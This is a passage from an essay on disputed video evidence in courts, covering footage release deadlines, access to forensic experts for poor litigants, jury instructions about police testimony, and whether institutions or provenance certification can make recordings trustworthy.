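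Deadlines address that more directly. A 2020 Colorado law generally gives police 21 days to release footage after a complaint of misconduct, or 45 if release would harm an investigation. California allows 45 days after police shootings and other serious uses of force, with longer delays in some cases. Colorado also lets fact-finders infer that footage an officer failed to record would have shown misconduct, except when the officer is on trial for a crime. That rule is valuable because people who doubt footage in general might stop finding missing footage suspicious. It also helps complainants whatever phone they own and whether or not anyone filmed them.

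### Experts for people who can't pay

A forensic expert can examine a disputed file, but a poor defendant may need the state to pay for one. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when his sanity is seriously in question. Courts have extended this right to other experts unevenly. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided the same year, the Court upheld the denial of experts to a defendant who had offered little more than assertions that they would be useful. A defendant who suspects that the police altered a video may therefore need evidence of tampering before a court will fund an expert to look for it.

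People bringing civil claims usually have no such right. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert and divide the cost between the parties, but they seldom do. Doing it routinely for disputed recordings would probably help poorer litigants more than any new detection software.

Better detection software may not reach these people. Young and colleagues recommend giving detection tools only to trusted partners, because forgers can use a public detector to improve their fakes. The advice is sound, but it leaves ordinary litigants dependent on whoever counts as trusted. Gregory calls this lack of access a "detection equity gap". WITNESS runs a service that passes disputed files to forensic experts, and Gregory told the Carnegie Council in early 2024 that perhaps most of its cases involved people dismissing real footage as fake. A charity can handle a few prominent cases this way, but not thousands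 of custody disputes.

### Telling jurors that a badge is not evidence

Judges commonly tell jurors that an officer's testimony deserves no special weight. This instruction costs nothing, and it is the same for a defendant with an overworked lawyer as for a rich defendant. There seems to be no good experiment on whether it works.

Research on related jury instructions is discouraging. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of judges' instructions to ignore inadmissible evidence and found that the evidence still influenced verdicts. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge gave a reason. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested a New Jersey instruction that explains the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. It made mock jurors less willing to convict whether the evidence was strong or weak, so it increased their doubt without helping them tell the two apart.

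An instruction about officers could have the same flaw and lead jurors to discount honest officers too. A judge who explained why rank is poor evidence of truthfulness might do better, though that is a guess based on studies of other subjects. The larger limitation is that detectives, prosecutors and judges, who seem to defer to officers most, never receive the instruction.

### Institutions as the backstop, and who checks them

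Gavin Wilde, a specialist in information warfare, thinks the search for technical fixes is a mistake. In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), he accepts that deepfakes are getting easier to make and harder to spot, but argues that better safeguards will be institutional, not digital. The "institutional backstop" in his subtitle echoes Rini's phrase. In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) place the problem in a long history of faked sound and pictures, and ask how law and policy could depend less on technology.

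History gives this some support, since newspapers recovered from the faked photographs of the 1890s through professional norms rather than detectors. Release deadlines, audits and court-appointed experts would still work if fakes became perfect, though the experts would have to examine a file's history instead of its contents. Signatures could still work too, but only if people trust the companies behind them.

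Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, raises that condition as an objection: "Provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions that validate them". He is criticizing technical fixes and, like Wilde, wants stronger institutions. But the objection also applies to Wilde's remedy, because many people no longer trust the institutions that would carry it out. Too much trust may be worse for a complainant than too little. Some jurors already trust the police too much, and an official certificate would give them another reason to do so.

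A certifier's approval is evidence that a recording is genuine only if the certifier would have refused a fake. If a laboratory approves 95% of genuine recordings and 5% of fakes, a genuine recording is 19 times as likely to be approved as a fake. If a police force vouches for all its own footage, a fake is as likely to be approved as a genuine recording, so the approval is not evidence, however senior the officer who signs the statement.

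Outsiders can often tell the difference. The BBC team published its steps, so a sceptic could compare the hills himself. A good laboratory publishes its error rates and sometimes reports results its clients don't want. C2PA's scheme meets this standard only in part. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that issues certificates and meets the published requirements can join the list of trusted signers, whatever its rank. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that the coalition certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers say, without examining the code.

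Someone who films only one arrest can't build up a record of accuracy. She needs an organization that will check her video for free, using the same methods it applies to police footage. New York City's police complaints board comes fairly close, though the police commissioner can still reject its recommendations, and most places have nothing like it.
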